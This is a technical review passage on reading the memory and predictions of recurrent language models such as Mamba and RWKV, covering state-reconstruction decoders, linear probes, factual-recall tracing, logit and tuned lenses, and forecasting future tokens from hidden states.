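Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from the final state of a pretrained Mamba that had processed it. The decoder starts as a copy of the same pretrained Mamba, and only the decoder's weights change during training. They did this for four model sizes from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained a separate decoder for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens.

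ROUGE F1 measures how much the rewritten text overlaps with the original. On 700 held-out texts, the 130M model scored a ROUGE F1 of 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256.

The score for four-token texts provides almost no evidence about the recurrent state, because the decoder also received the convolutional state, which covers all four tokens. In a 256-token text, the convolutional state directly covers only the end, so most of what the decoder recovered must have come from information that passed through the recurrent state, or from guessing.

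Some kinds of text survived much better than others. These are the 130M model's scores at 256 tokens:

| Text | ROUGE F1 |
|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numeric tokens | 0.5 |

For single words, Hossain and colleagues used an omission rate, which is 1 minus the token's count in the rewritten text divided by its count in the original. If "42" occurs four times in the original and once in the rewritten text, its omission rate is 75%. The measure ignores position, so a number in the wrong sentence still counts as kept. On news text, the 130M model's decoder omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, while the 1.4B model's decoder omitted 22.7% and 12.3%.

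The larger model probably retains more of the text, since its recurrent state has more than five times as many numbers. But its decoder is also a 1.4B model, and so is better at reading the state and guessing the text, which means the comparison doesn't isolate memory. The 790M model outperformed the 1.4B model at 64 and 256 tokens despite having a smaller state, which suggests that how well the decoder trains also affects the scores.

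When the decoder got a number wrong, it usually got most of the characters wrong. The wrong numbers were typically two or three characters long, and it took a median of two edits to correct them. Tokenisation may explain why the phone numbers from the 8B models were partly correct instead. The 8B Mamba-2 reads phone numbers one digit at a time, so it can lose one digit and keep the next. The smaller Mamba models have single tokens for numbers such as 13 and 62, which they are more likely to keep or lose whole.

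The state can also preserve which token occurred but not how many times. When a text consisted of one token repeated up to 256 times, the decoder produced the right token more than 90% of the time. But except in the shortest texts, it typically kept repeating the token until it reached the 300-token limit.

The effect of position is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, the decoder omits tokens from the start of a text up to six times as often as tokens from the end. According to the caption of the plot cited for this claim, errors are more common at later positions. The main text fits the mechanism better, since information written to the state earlier has gone through more steps of decay. The caption could still be right if the plot counts errors by position. The decoder writes from left to right, so dropping one word early puts every later word out of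 place, and such a count will show errors accumulating towards the end.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) makes it less clear which part of a text is recovered better, because a primacy effect means better recall of the start of a list. The paper tests Mamba 1.4B and Falcon Mamba 7B by giving them a list of facts such as "Mike likes Todd" and asking them to complete one. Determining whether reconstruction is better at the start or the end of a text would require aligning each reconstructed text with its original before counting the errors.

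### How much a decoder can guess

A decoder that starts as a language model can write plausible English from an empty state. If it has recovered "the capital of France is", it will add "Paris" whether or not the state still contains the word. Correct guesses like this raise the ROUGE score. The decoder may also fail to recover something that the state does contain, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the state contains. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may be the decoder's fault. They don't report a control with an empty state, which would have shown how much the decoder can guess.

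The higher omission rate for numbers has two possible explanations. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba retains less about tokens that were rare in its training data. In their sample of the Pile, Mamba's training corpus, each distinct numeric token occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for determiners such as "the". But determiners are also easier to guess from the words around them, so a decoder would omit more numbers even if the state held both equally well. Either explanation could also account for Hossain and colleagues' finding that less predictable texts have higher omission rates.

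The random numbers are the best test of whether the decoder is guessing from context, because context doesn't help predict them. The decoder scored 0.5 on them, recovering almost nothing. Either Mamba doesn't store such sequences, or the decoder never learned to read them because it was trained on ordinary text. Training a new decoder on random numbers, with the same frozen Mamba, would show which explanation is right.

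Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, ran a control on other kinds of model by training decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from a single vector, the encoder's last-layer output at the final token. Some of the frozen encoders had learned to predict the next token, some had learned to reproduce their input (autoencoders), and some were untrained. The table gives the share of tokens the decoder got right for transformers and for the masked mixer, an attention-free design.

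| Frozen encoder | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Trained to predict the next token | 5.01% | 5.48% |
| Trained to reproduce its input | 33.5% | 76.96% |

Next-token training appears to have added less than one percentage point compared with no training at all. These percentages don't apply to Mamba, whose recurrent state is hundreds of times larger than the vectors Badger used, but the control would work just as well on it.

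One could also measure what the state adds in bits. Let q be the probability that the decoder gives each correct token when it has the state s, and $q_0$ the probability from a decoder trained without any state. The average gain per token is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log_2 \frac{q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s)}{q_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

If the decoder without the state assigns a probability of 1/16 to a number in the earlier text and the decoder with the state assigns it 1/2, the state has supplied 3 bits of information. If both assign "the" a probability of 0.9, the state has supplied no information about that word, even though ROUGE would count it as recovered.

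Estimates of what a state retains also depend on the method used to read it. For example, Wang and Reid used a lens that was not trained for reconstruction, and could read only about seven words of an 80-word list from Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 states.

Even a model that predicts well is likely to lose some of the earlier text. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a handful of the earlier tokens, so training doesn't reward a model for keeping the rest in one vector. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, prove a related result for a known hidden Markov source, a random process that moves between hidden conditions and emits a token at each step. If every move between conditions has a positive probability, a state of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits is enough to answer any question about the future to within an error of ε, however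 long the past is. Language is more complex than such a source, but the result shows that a state can be nearly perfect for prediction and still be almost useless for reconstructing the text.

### Forgetting when there is room to remember

In the ordinary phone-book task, the prompt lists every entry before naming the person to look up, so the model would have to store them all. Yarden and colleagues instead name the person first, then list the phone book, and then ask for the number. A model that made full use of the name would need to store only that person's ten-digit number, about 33 bits.

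Pretrained Mamba models still do badly at looking up information when the question comes before the text. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* found that they lag behind transformers in this setting. But when Jelassi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a similar lookup task with the key at the start, the recurrent models solved it perfectly, even on strings longer than any in training. Recurrent models can therefore learn this kind of lookup, but they don't seem to learn it reliably from ordinary pretraining.

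Yarden and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 models: NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model, on phone books of up to 200 entries, and Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral-Mamba, on up to 500. They wrote each prompt both with and without the word "target" directly before the entry the model needs. The word adds at most two tokens, yet it more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phone books. Since the state is the same size in both versions, its size can't explain the difference.

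Yarden and colleagues next tested whether the number was missing from the state or the model had failed to read it out. They replaced the phone number in each entry with one of 20 professions and trained linear probes on each layer's flattened state to identify the target person's profession, using states from the end of the target entry and from later points in the list. The profession was easier to read in the flagged version and became readable at considerably earlier layers. The probes couldn't rely on knowledge of English, as Hossain and colleagues' decoder could, because the professions were random and a guess would be right only 5% of the time. A linear probe could miss content stored in a more complicated form, but each layer's own readout from the state is also linear. The result therefore suggests that the problem is mainly in how the model writes to the state and preserves what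 it has written.

Yarden and colleagues then directly changed how strongly Mamba-2 writes to its state by altering its gate, Δ. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.1, a head keeps 90% of its old state and multiplies the new write by 0.1. With Δ = 0.5, it keeps 61% and multiplies the new write by 0.5. They recorded the gates at the ten digits of the target number in the flagged run and copied them into the unflagged run at the same digits. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying the unflagged run's gates into the flagged run lowered accuracy to the unflagged level.

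They also multiplied the unflagged gates at those ten digits by a constant. Large factors brought accuracy close to 100%, and factors well below 1 brought it close to zero. This method requires knowing where the target is, so it doesn't fix the problem, but it shows that the state had enough room for the number.

The gates are set wrongly because the necessary information arrives too late. Each layer computes its gates from the current token's vector alone, so a gate can favour the target only if that vector already indicates that the entry matches the name given at the start. Yarden and colleagues trained probes to distinguish target entries from the others using each layer's token vectors. The probes succeeded within one or two layers with the flag, but kept improving for nearly ten layers without it. Similar probes on the gates succeeded only several layers after that.

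Copying flagged gates into the first layer, then into the first two, and so on, showed which layers mattered. Nearly all of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the token vectors already identified the target entry, but the gates did not yet reflect it. By the time the gates did, many of the layers that needed to store the number had already processed it.

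These experiments rule out state size as the only cause of forgetting. It may still be the main cause when the question comes last, or when a text contains more than the state can hold. The evidence comes from one synthetic task and only from Mamba-2, though Mamba-3 sets its gates in a similar way. When a probe finds nothing, the state may have been too small, or the model may not have identified the content as important in time to store it. Researchers who control the text can test the second possibility by putting a marker directly before the content and probing again.

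### Facts that come from the weights

If a fact is stored in the weights, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, the state needs to carry only enough information for the model to retrieve the fact and have it available when it must answer.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced this process in Mamba-2.8B. They ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its internal vectors. Then they ran it with Pelé in place of Jordan, which makes the model answer "soccer", and replaced one vector at a time with the saved version. The effect of each replacement is

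$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If it is 0.80 with Jordan, 0.05 with Pelé and 0.35 after the replacement, the effect is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4.

Across 400 facts, replacing a vector in the residual stream had the most effect at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. At the last token of the prompt, a replacement did almost nothing up to layer 46 of 64, and after that it restored the answer completely. The outputs of the recurrent layers had strong effects only at this last token. The model thus seems to identify the subject where its name ends and to move the information needed for the answer to the end of the prompt in much later layers.

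A second experiment fits this account. Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the subject's tokens from passing information to later positions, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell when they did this in the early layers, where the model combines the parts of a name, or around layers 43 to 48.

They also changed facts in the weights, using a method called ROME that was first developed for transformers. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k is the vector that the matrix receives at the subject's last token, and v is a value that makes the model give the new answer. In its simplest form, the edit is

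$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

so that $W'k = v$, while any key perpendicular to k gets the same value as before. On 2,000 facts, edits to any of three matrices in a Mamba block worked in a range of early and middle layers. The best results came from the output matrix, which writes the block's result into the residual stream. With this matrix, edits after about layer 43 no longer carried over well to rewordings of the question, which makes sense if the model is already moving the subject's information onward by then.

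Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) intervened more precisely in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. Because the recurrence is linear, token j's contribution to a layer's output at a later token t is a separate term, $C_t A_t \cdots A_{j+1} B_j x_j$. They set this term to zero for chosen pairs of tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

Endy and colleagues cut the path from the subject to the last token in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2, using 672 facts that all the models had answered correctly. The cut lowered the probability of the right answer, most clearly in the layers somewhat past the middle. Sen Sharma and colleagues had tried a similar cut but decided against it, because the short convolution spreads each token into the next three inputs and their model could often still refer to the token they had removed. Such a leak should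 make the cut look less damaging than it is, so it is unlikely to explain the drop that Endy and colleagues found.

Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels by how quickly they lose information. Cutting only the slowest third did almost as much damage as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest third did very little damage.

One of their results is a reason for caution about the method. In Mamba-1, when they removed the last token's contribution to its own output in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this. Removing a contribution in this way puts the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so the method is more reliable for locating an effect than for measuring its size.

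The most promising place to look for a fact from the weights is in the slowly decaying numbers of the recurrent state, read after the end of the subject's name. In Mamba-2.8B, the first layers to try are around 43 to 48, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way up. A probe on much lower layers is more likely to find the name than anything the model has retrieved about the subject.

However, neither study decoded what passes through these layers. It could be the answer itself, or a description of the subject that later layers use to compute the answer. For each of 26 kinds of fact, Sen Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear map from the subject's vector in the residual stream to the model's answer. The map got more than half of the facts right for only 10 kinds, and did poorly where there were many possible answers. For those facts, a linear probe on the subject's vector may fail even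 when the model answers correctly, and it is better to probe the last token of the prompt.

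## Reading the next-token prediction before the final layer

A recurrent model predicts the next token from what it has retained of the earlier text. This prediction forms gradually over the layers, and a lens can show what the model would predict if it stopped at any given layer.

### The logit lens

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the final vector is the vector at layer ℓ plus all the updates still to come:

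$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U$$

Here Norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens, which dates from 2020 and takes its name from the technical term for these scores, sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The logit lens needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2. Because layers only add to the vector, we would expect its coordinates to stay the same from one layer to the next, but this isn't guaranteed, and in many models they change.

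Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues documented several failures of the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). On one passage, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. It also favoured some words over others regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

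They suggest two causes. The later updates may not average to zero, in which case leaving them out removes a constant that the unembedding relies on. The coordinates may also drift between layers, especially when a few are far larger than the rest. Wang and Reid found an extreme example in Mamba-2, where one of the residual stream's 2,560 coordinates is 128 times the median size midway through the network and makes up, on average, 85% of the vector's squared length across the middle layers. The final normalisation divides by the vector's overall size, so a change in that one coordinate rescales all the others that the lens uses.

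### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "tea", "milk" and "jam", and a residual stream of three numbers, which the unembedding uses directly as the words' scores, without normalisation. For one prompt the final scores are (3, 1, 0), so the model predicts "tea". At an earlier layer the vector is (1, 3, 4). This layer stores the scores for "tea" and "milk" in each other's positions, and its third number includes a constant 4 that later layers remove.

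| Reading of the earlier layer | Scores | tea | milk | jam | Distance from final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 3, 4) | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.56 bits |
| With b = (0, 0, −4) | (1, 3, 0) | 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 2.11 bits |
| With b, and A swapping the first two numbers | (3, 1, 0) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0 bits |

The logit lens gives "jam", adding only the constant b changes this to "milk", and the full correction gives "tea". If this were the only prompt, a different constant could have fixed everything. But if a second prompt has the earlier vector (3, 1, 4) and the final scores (1, 3, 0), the same A and b give the right answer again, while no single constant could be right for both prompts, so the matrix A is needed.

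The distance in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also what training minimises. With p as the model's final distribution and q as the lens's distribution, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the token that actually came next. This makes it less likely to learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Hewitt and Liang used random labels to demonstrate this problem in probes. Matching the model's prediction doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a map can still learn to produce a prediction before the model has computed it.

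Belrose and colleagues fit a tuned lens as follows:

1. Freeze the model and choose text similar to its training data but not part of it. They used validation data in chunks of 2,048 tokens.
2. Set every A to the identity matrix and every b to zero, so that each map starts out as the logit lens.
3. Run the model and record the residual vector at every layer and the final distribution at every position.
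4. Adjust each A and b by gradient descent to reduce the average KL divergence. They took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, using Nesterov momentum, a learning rate falling linearly from 1.0, gradients clipped to a norm of 1 and a weight decay of 0.001.
5. Evaluate the lens on separate text.

This takes less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. Wider models may need more steps. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, used 250 steps for widths below 1,000, 500 for widths between 1,000 and 2,000, and up to 750 for widths above 2,000.

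For Mamba 2.8B, each map has 2,560 × 2,560 + 2,560 numbers, or about 6.6 million. Learning a new unembedding would take about 130 million per layer. A lens can also keep working after some changes to the model. Belrose and colleagues tested a lens trained on LLaMA 13B on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and found that it worked almost as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

### How far to trust a reading

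A lens could predict the output well from features that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the tuned lens. They erased each one from the residual stream and measured how much the model's output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

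That supports using the lens to predict the coming output, but the lens is less reliable for showing the intermediate steps. Training rewards a map for giving the final answer as early as possible, even if the model is still computing something else at that layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the tuned lens skips more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens does.

Wang and Reid's results for Mamba-2 fit this. On six kinds of task, they scored each lens from 0 to 1 on whether it could recover concepts that the model needs but does not write. The tuned lens scored higher than the logit lens on only three of the six. It scored 0.441 against 0.379 on two-step questions, but 0.279 against 0.292 on typo correction. In Pythia 2.8B, it scored higher on five. To recover these unwritten concepts, Wang and Reid relied mainly on the Jacobian lens, which is built from derivatives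 rather than trained to match the output.

Reading predictions at earlier layers is useful because the sequence of predictions may reveal something that the model's final output doesn't. Belrose and colleagues recorded these sequences in Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks and fitted outlier detectors to those from normal prompts. On five tasks, the better detector almost perfectly identified prompts with an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer. However, a simpler detector based on distances between middle-layer vectors did equally well on those five, so the lens wasn't essential.

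### Results on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba 790M, 1.4B and 2.8B and for RWKV-v4 3B, following the original procedure as closely as possible. All four models had been trained on the Pile, and the lenses were trained on part of its validation set.

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a lens gives to the tokens that actually came next. If a lens gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4. The tuned lens had a significantly lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. A recurrent model's prediction can therefore be read before the last layer, and more accurately at later layers.

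The extended version of the paper also compares model sizes. At every size, the Mamba lens had a higher perplexity than the RWKV and Pythia lenses at the same fraction of the model's depth. With the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV were similar in the later layers, but Mamba was much worse in the early ones.

Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's tied embeddings. Mamba uses one matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores, while the other models in the comparison use two. Before the first layer of a tied model, the residual vector is the input token's row of that matrix. The lens compares this row with every row in the matrix, and the row usually matches itself best, so if the input token is "like", an early layer tends to decode to "like".

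Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices makes the logit lens show the input token in early layers only if those layers leave the vector close to where it started, as they apparently do in Mamba. GPT-2 also ties these matrices, but its first layer already changes the vector a great deal, so the logit lens rarely shows the input token in its early layers.

It is also odd that the *tuned* lens ranks the input token first in the example that Paulo and colleagues show from a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Words seldom follow themselves, so a lens trained to match the final output should learn not to do this. One possible reason is that 250 training steps may be too few. Each map starts as the identity, so in a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the lens starts by repeating the input and has to unlearn this. Training the lenses for longer, or fitting them to a Mamba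 with separate matrices, would help test this explanation.

Paulo and colleagues report only how well the lenses predict. They don't repeat the erasure test on Mamba or RWKV, so the evidence that a tuned lens relies on the same features as the model still comes from transformers.

### Why the method carries over, and what it misses

The derivation of the lens doesn't depend on what $F_\ell$ contains, so a layer can use attention, a Mamba recurrence or RWKV's mixing blocks, as long as it normalises its input and adds its output to the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues point out that modern recurrent models share this structure with transformers.

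The same generality means that the lens leaves out the recurrent states of the remaining layers. Each remaining update also depends on its layer's state, so it would be more accurate to write it as $F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'}, s_{\ell',t-1})$, but the lens receives only $h_\ell$. If two texts give the same vector at layer 20 but leave different states in layer 50, the lens gives the same reading for both, even though the model may predict different words.

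The vector at the bottom of Mamba depends only on the current token, so a lens there gives the same prediction after "the" in a recipe as in a court ruling. Each layer above adds information from its own state, which is one reason perplexity falls with depth.

Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment with Jordan and Pelé suggests how late this can happen. Up to layer 46 of 64, the vector at the prompt's last token contained almost nothing that could distinguish "basketball" from "soccer", so no lens could have read the answer there, although the upper layers had already stored what the model needed at earlier tokens. A wrong reading from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

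The tuned lens also predicts only the next token, since it is trained to match the next-token distribution. To predict later tokens, researchers need a map trained on those tokens, as in Future Lens.

### Lenses for much larger models

A full matrix for every layer becomes expensive as models get wider. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce the cost with a system called OmniLens. It replaces the full matrix with the identity plus a product of two thin matrices:

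$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} P_\ell Q_\ell$$

Here $P_\ell$ has d rows and r columns, $Q_\ell$ has r rows and d columns, and α is a fixed scale. Each map then has 2dr + d parameters instead of d² + d. LLaMA-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, so with r = 64 each map has about 1.06 million parameters instead of 67 million. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 of these lenses on it. Six lenses in each of the 80 layers read the residual stream and the attention and feed-forward parts, and there is one more lens at each end of the network. The lenses have 509 million parameters in total, while a single full matrix per layer would require 5.4 billion.

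Comparing full distributions over 128,256 tokens during training takes a lot of memory. To reduce this, OmniLens computes the KL terms exactly only for the model's most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a random sample, weighted so that the estimate is right on average. On GPT-2 Small, this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 8.2 GB.

The thin matrices lose some accuracy, mostly in the early layers. On GPT-2 Small, an OmniLens map gave the same top token as a full tuned lens 88.8% of the time at the last layer but only 56.7% at the first. The 70B lenses still outperformed the logit lens at detecting inserted instructions on some tasks, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.68 on the ARC-Easy science questions. The team also ran eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model, which showed that training can run at that size but did not produce a usable lens.

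All of these models are transformers, and nothing comparable seems to exist for recurrent models. The trained lenses for Mamba and RWKV cover the residual stream of models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron hybrid, but the logit lens needs no training.

OmniLens maps should work on a recurrent model's residual stream without changes. For Mamba-2 2.7B, 64 of them would have about 21 million parameters, compared with 420 million for full matrices. The recurrent state is harder to read because OmniLens takes only vectors as wide as the residual stream. A full matrix from one layer's 655,360 state numbers to the residual stream would need about 1.7 billion weights. A product of two thin matrices with inner dimension r = 64 would need about 42 million, which is feasible. Training one such map per layer to match the model's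 final distribution would show how much of the next-token prediction can be read from each layer's state alone.

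## Reading tokens further ahead

The tuned lens stops at the next token. A purely recurrent model offers an exact way to go further: save the states of all its layers, load them into a second copy of the model, and let that copy write. Let $\mathcal{S}_t$ be every layer's state after token t, including the convolutional states. Together with the next input token, $\mathcal{S}_t$ determines everything the model computes from there on, so it also fixes the probability of every continuation:

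$$P(x_{t+2}, \dots, x_{t+k} \mid \mathcal{S}_t, x_{t+1}) = \prod_{j=2}^{k} p(x_{t+j} \mid \mathcal{S}_{t+j-2}, x_{t+j-1})$$

The formula starts at token t+2 because the state alone doesn't determine token t+1. The model predicts token t+1 from the residual stream at token t, which also depends on token t. To forecast token t+1, one can save the state from before token t and feed token t in again.

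If the program always picks the most probable token, the copy writes what the original would have written. If it samples, the copy has the same probabilities as the original, but the words also depend on the random numbers.

A hybrid needs its attention cache copied too, and rounding can make the copy less accurate. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) tested the effect of rounding on Kimi-Linear, which has 20 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 7 attention layers. Rounding its recurrent states from 32 to 16 bits changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.045. That is small for one token, but a single changed word early in a continuation can change the rest of the text.

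Copying the state and running the model from it takes as much compute as generating the text, and it doesn't show where in the state the forecast comes from. The open problem is how much of the upcoming text a probe that uses little compute, such as a linear map, can predict from the state without running the model, and from which layers.

### Why the state must hold more than the next prediction

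Training scores a language model only on next-token predictions, but it still favors states that carry information about later tokens. Suppose half the texts in a collection say "born in Lyon, France" and the other half say "born in Leeds, England". A comma follows either city, so a model whose state was the same for both prefixes could still predict the comma perfectly. But because the comma is the same in both texts, reading it wouldn't restore the distinction, and the model could then do no better than give each country a probability of 1/2. Its loss on the country would be $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, whereas a model whose state kept the prefixes distinct could have zero loss.

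A model can avoid this penalty in two ways, both of which give the same loss. Its state can keep "Lyon", from which the network computes "France" after the comma, or its state can already contain "France".

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, prove a general version of the argument. If a state contains everything in the past that helps predict the next observation at every step, and its new value depends only on its old value and the new observation, then it also contains everything in the past that helps predict the whole future. Recurrent states meet the second condition by design, so a recurrent model that predicted text perfectly would have to carry all the information the past holds about what comes later. Real models meet the first condition only approximately, and the theorem doesn't establish how easy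 the information is to extract.

Predictive-state models make reading further ahead easy by construction, because each number in the state is the expected value of some feature of the coming observations. Downey and colleagues built recurrent networks on this idea in 2017. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi use random cosine functions of the next few observations as the features, and prove that under certain conditions 2p + 1 of them are enough to determine a p-dimensional state. They point out that data alone generally can't identify the states of ordinary state-space models. Two training runs can store the same content in different coordinates, so each Mamba model will probably need its own probe.

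### Telling a forecast from a memory

A probe that predicts "France" from the state after "Lyon" may have detected only "Lyon", just as a probe for "Seattle" may have detected only "Space Needle". This problem is worse for future tokens than for most other targets, because the state is the model's memory of the text, and the text is usually the best predictor of what comes next.

The most basic control is a baseline predictor that is given the preceding tokens but not the hidden state. A small language model is a better baseline than a table of word pairs because it can also use earlier words. A second baseline should be given only the model's next-token distribution. For example, "York" often follows "New", so a probe could predict "York" correctly just by detecting that "New" is the likely next token.

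Another control uses two recurrent models and only prompts that they continue differently. It trains one probe on each model's state to predict the first model's continuation. Both models have read the same text, so if the first model's state gives better predictions, this suggests that the probe found something specific to that model. The difference could still come from the two models remembering different parts of the text, so comparing their recall of the prompts would help.

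The cleanest solution is to choose a target that the probe can't compute. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) gave a transformer random numbers $x_n$ and used a linear probe to look for $\sin(10x_n)$ in its internal vectors. The correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe that finds the sine can't have computed it from $x_n$ itself. Ordinary text seldom offers such targets, so much of the clearest evidence comes from artificial sequences.

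### Belief states in small networks

If a source repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, an observer who sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed one. In both cases the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 probability of being 1 in the second.

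The observer's probabilities for the source's hidden condition make up a belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in condition i emits x and moves to condition j, the belief after seeing x is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief state fixes the probabilities of the entire future, and different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction.

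In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden conditions. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number residual vector to the correct belief about which condition the source was in. The correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the mapped vectors reproduced it. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

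Shai and colleagues' second source emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's mapped vectors matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions it didn't need for the next token. The researchers could recover this geometry only by joining the vectors from all layers. It was gone in the last layer, presumably because the model no longer needs those distinctions just before it outputs a prediction. Reading only the final layer may therefore miss information about later tokens.

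The main evidence for recurrent networks comes from Riechers, Elliott and Shai's *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025). They trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks, each with four layers of 64 units, on sequences of eight tokens. A linear map from the joined activations of all layers recovered the beliefs. For the LSTM, the similarities between mapped vectors matched those between correct beliefs with an R² of at least 0.99 on three sources. The fit was poor for untrained networks, so the linear map was not just assembling the beliefs from remembered tokens.

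In a GRU or a plain recurrent network, a layer's output is its recurrent state, so the result for those two designs concerns the state. An LSTM also has a separate memory cell. All of these networks are tiny, and eight tokens is a very short text.

The evidence for Mamba is less direct. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small models on sequences that each came from a new source with five hidden conditions. They then compared the uncertainty of each model's predictions with the correct value. Mamba was off by 0.024 bits on average, a transformer of similar size by 0.049 and an LSTM by 0.411. A transformer tuned for the task was off by 0.000075 bits, so the comparison doesn't show that Mamba is the better design.

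Agarwal and colleagues also found that Mamba's final-layer vectors, which are layer outputs rather than recurrent states, form five clusters, one per hidden condition. The paper describes the training target as the next observation in one place and as the hidden condition in another. If the target was the hidden condition, an accurate model would form such clusters in its last layer just by giving the right answer. These results don't show whether a Mamba state holds the belief in a form that a linear probe could read.

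### Future Lens

For ordinary text, the standard reference is Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*. They worked with GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer transformer, and tried to predict up to four tokens of its output from one residual vector at one position. They write N = 0 for the next token, N = 1 for the one after it, and so on. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model's output is "New" at N = 0 and "York" at N = 1. They compared four methods:

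- **Direct vocabulary map.** A linear map turns the vector into scores for the token at a chosen N.
- **Map to a future vector.** A linear map predicts the final-layer vector that the model will have N tokens later, and the model's own unembedding turns this into scores.
- **Fixed prompt.** The researchers run the model on a generic prompt such as "Tell me something about", replace the vector at its last token with the saved one, in the same layer, and let the model continue.
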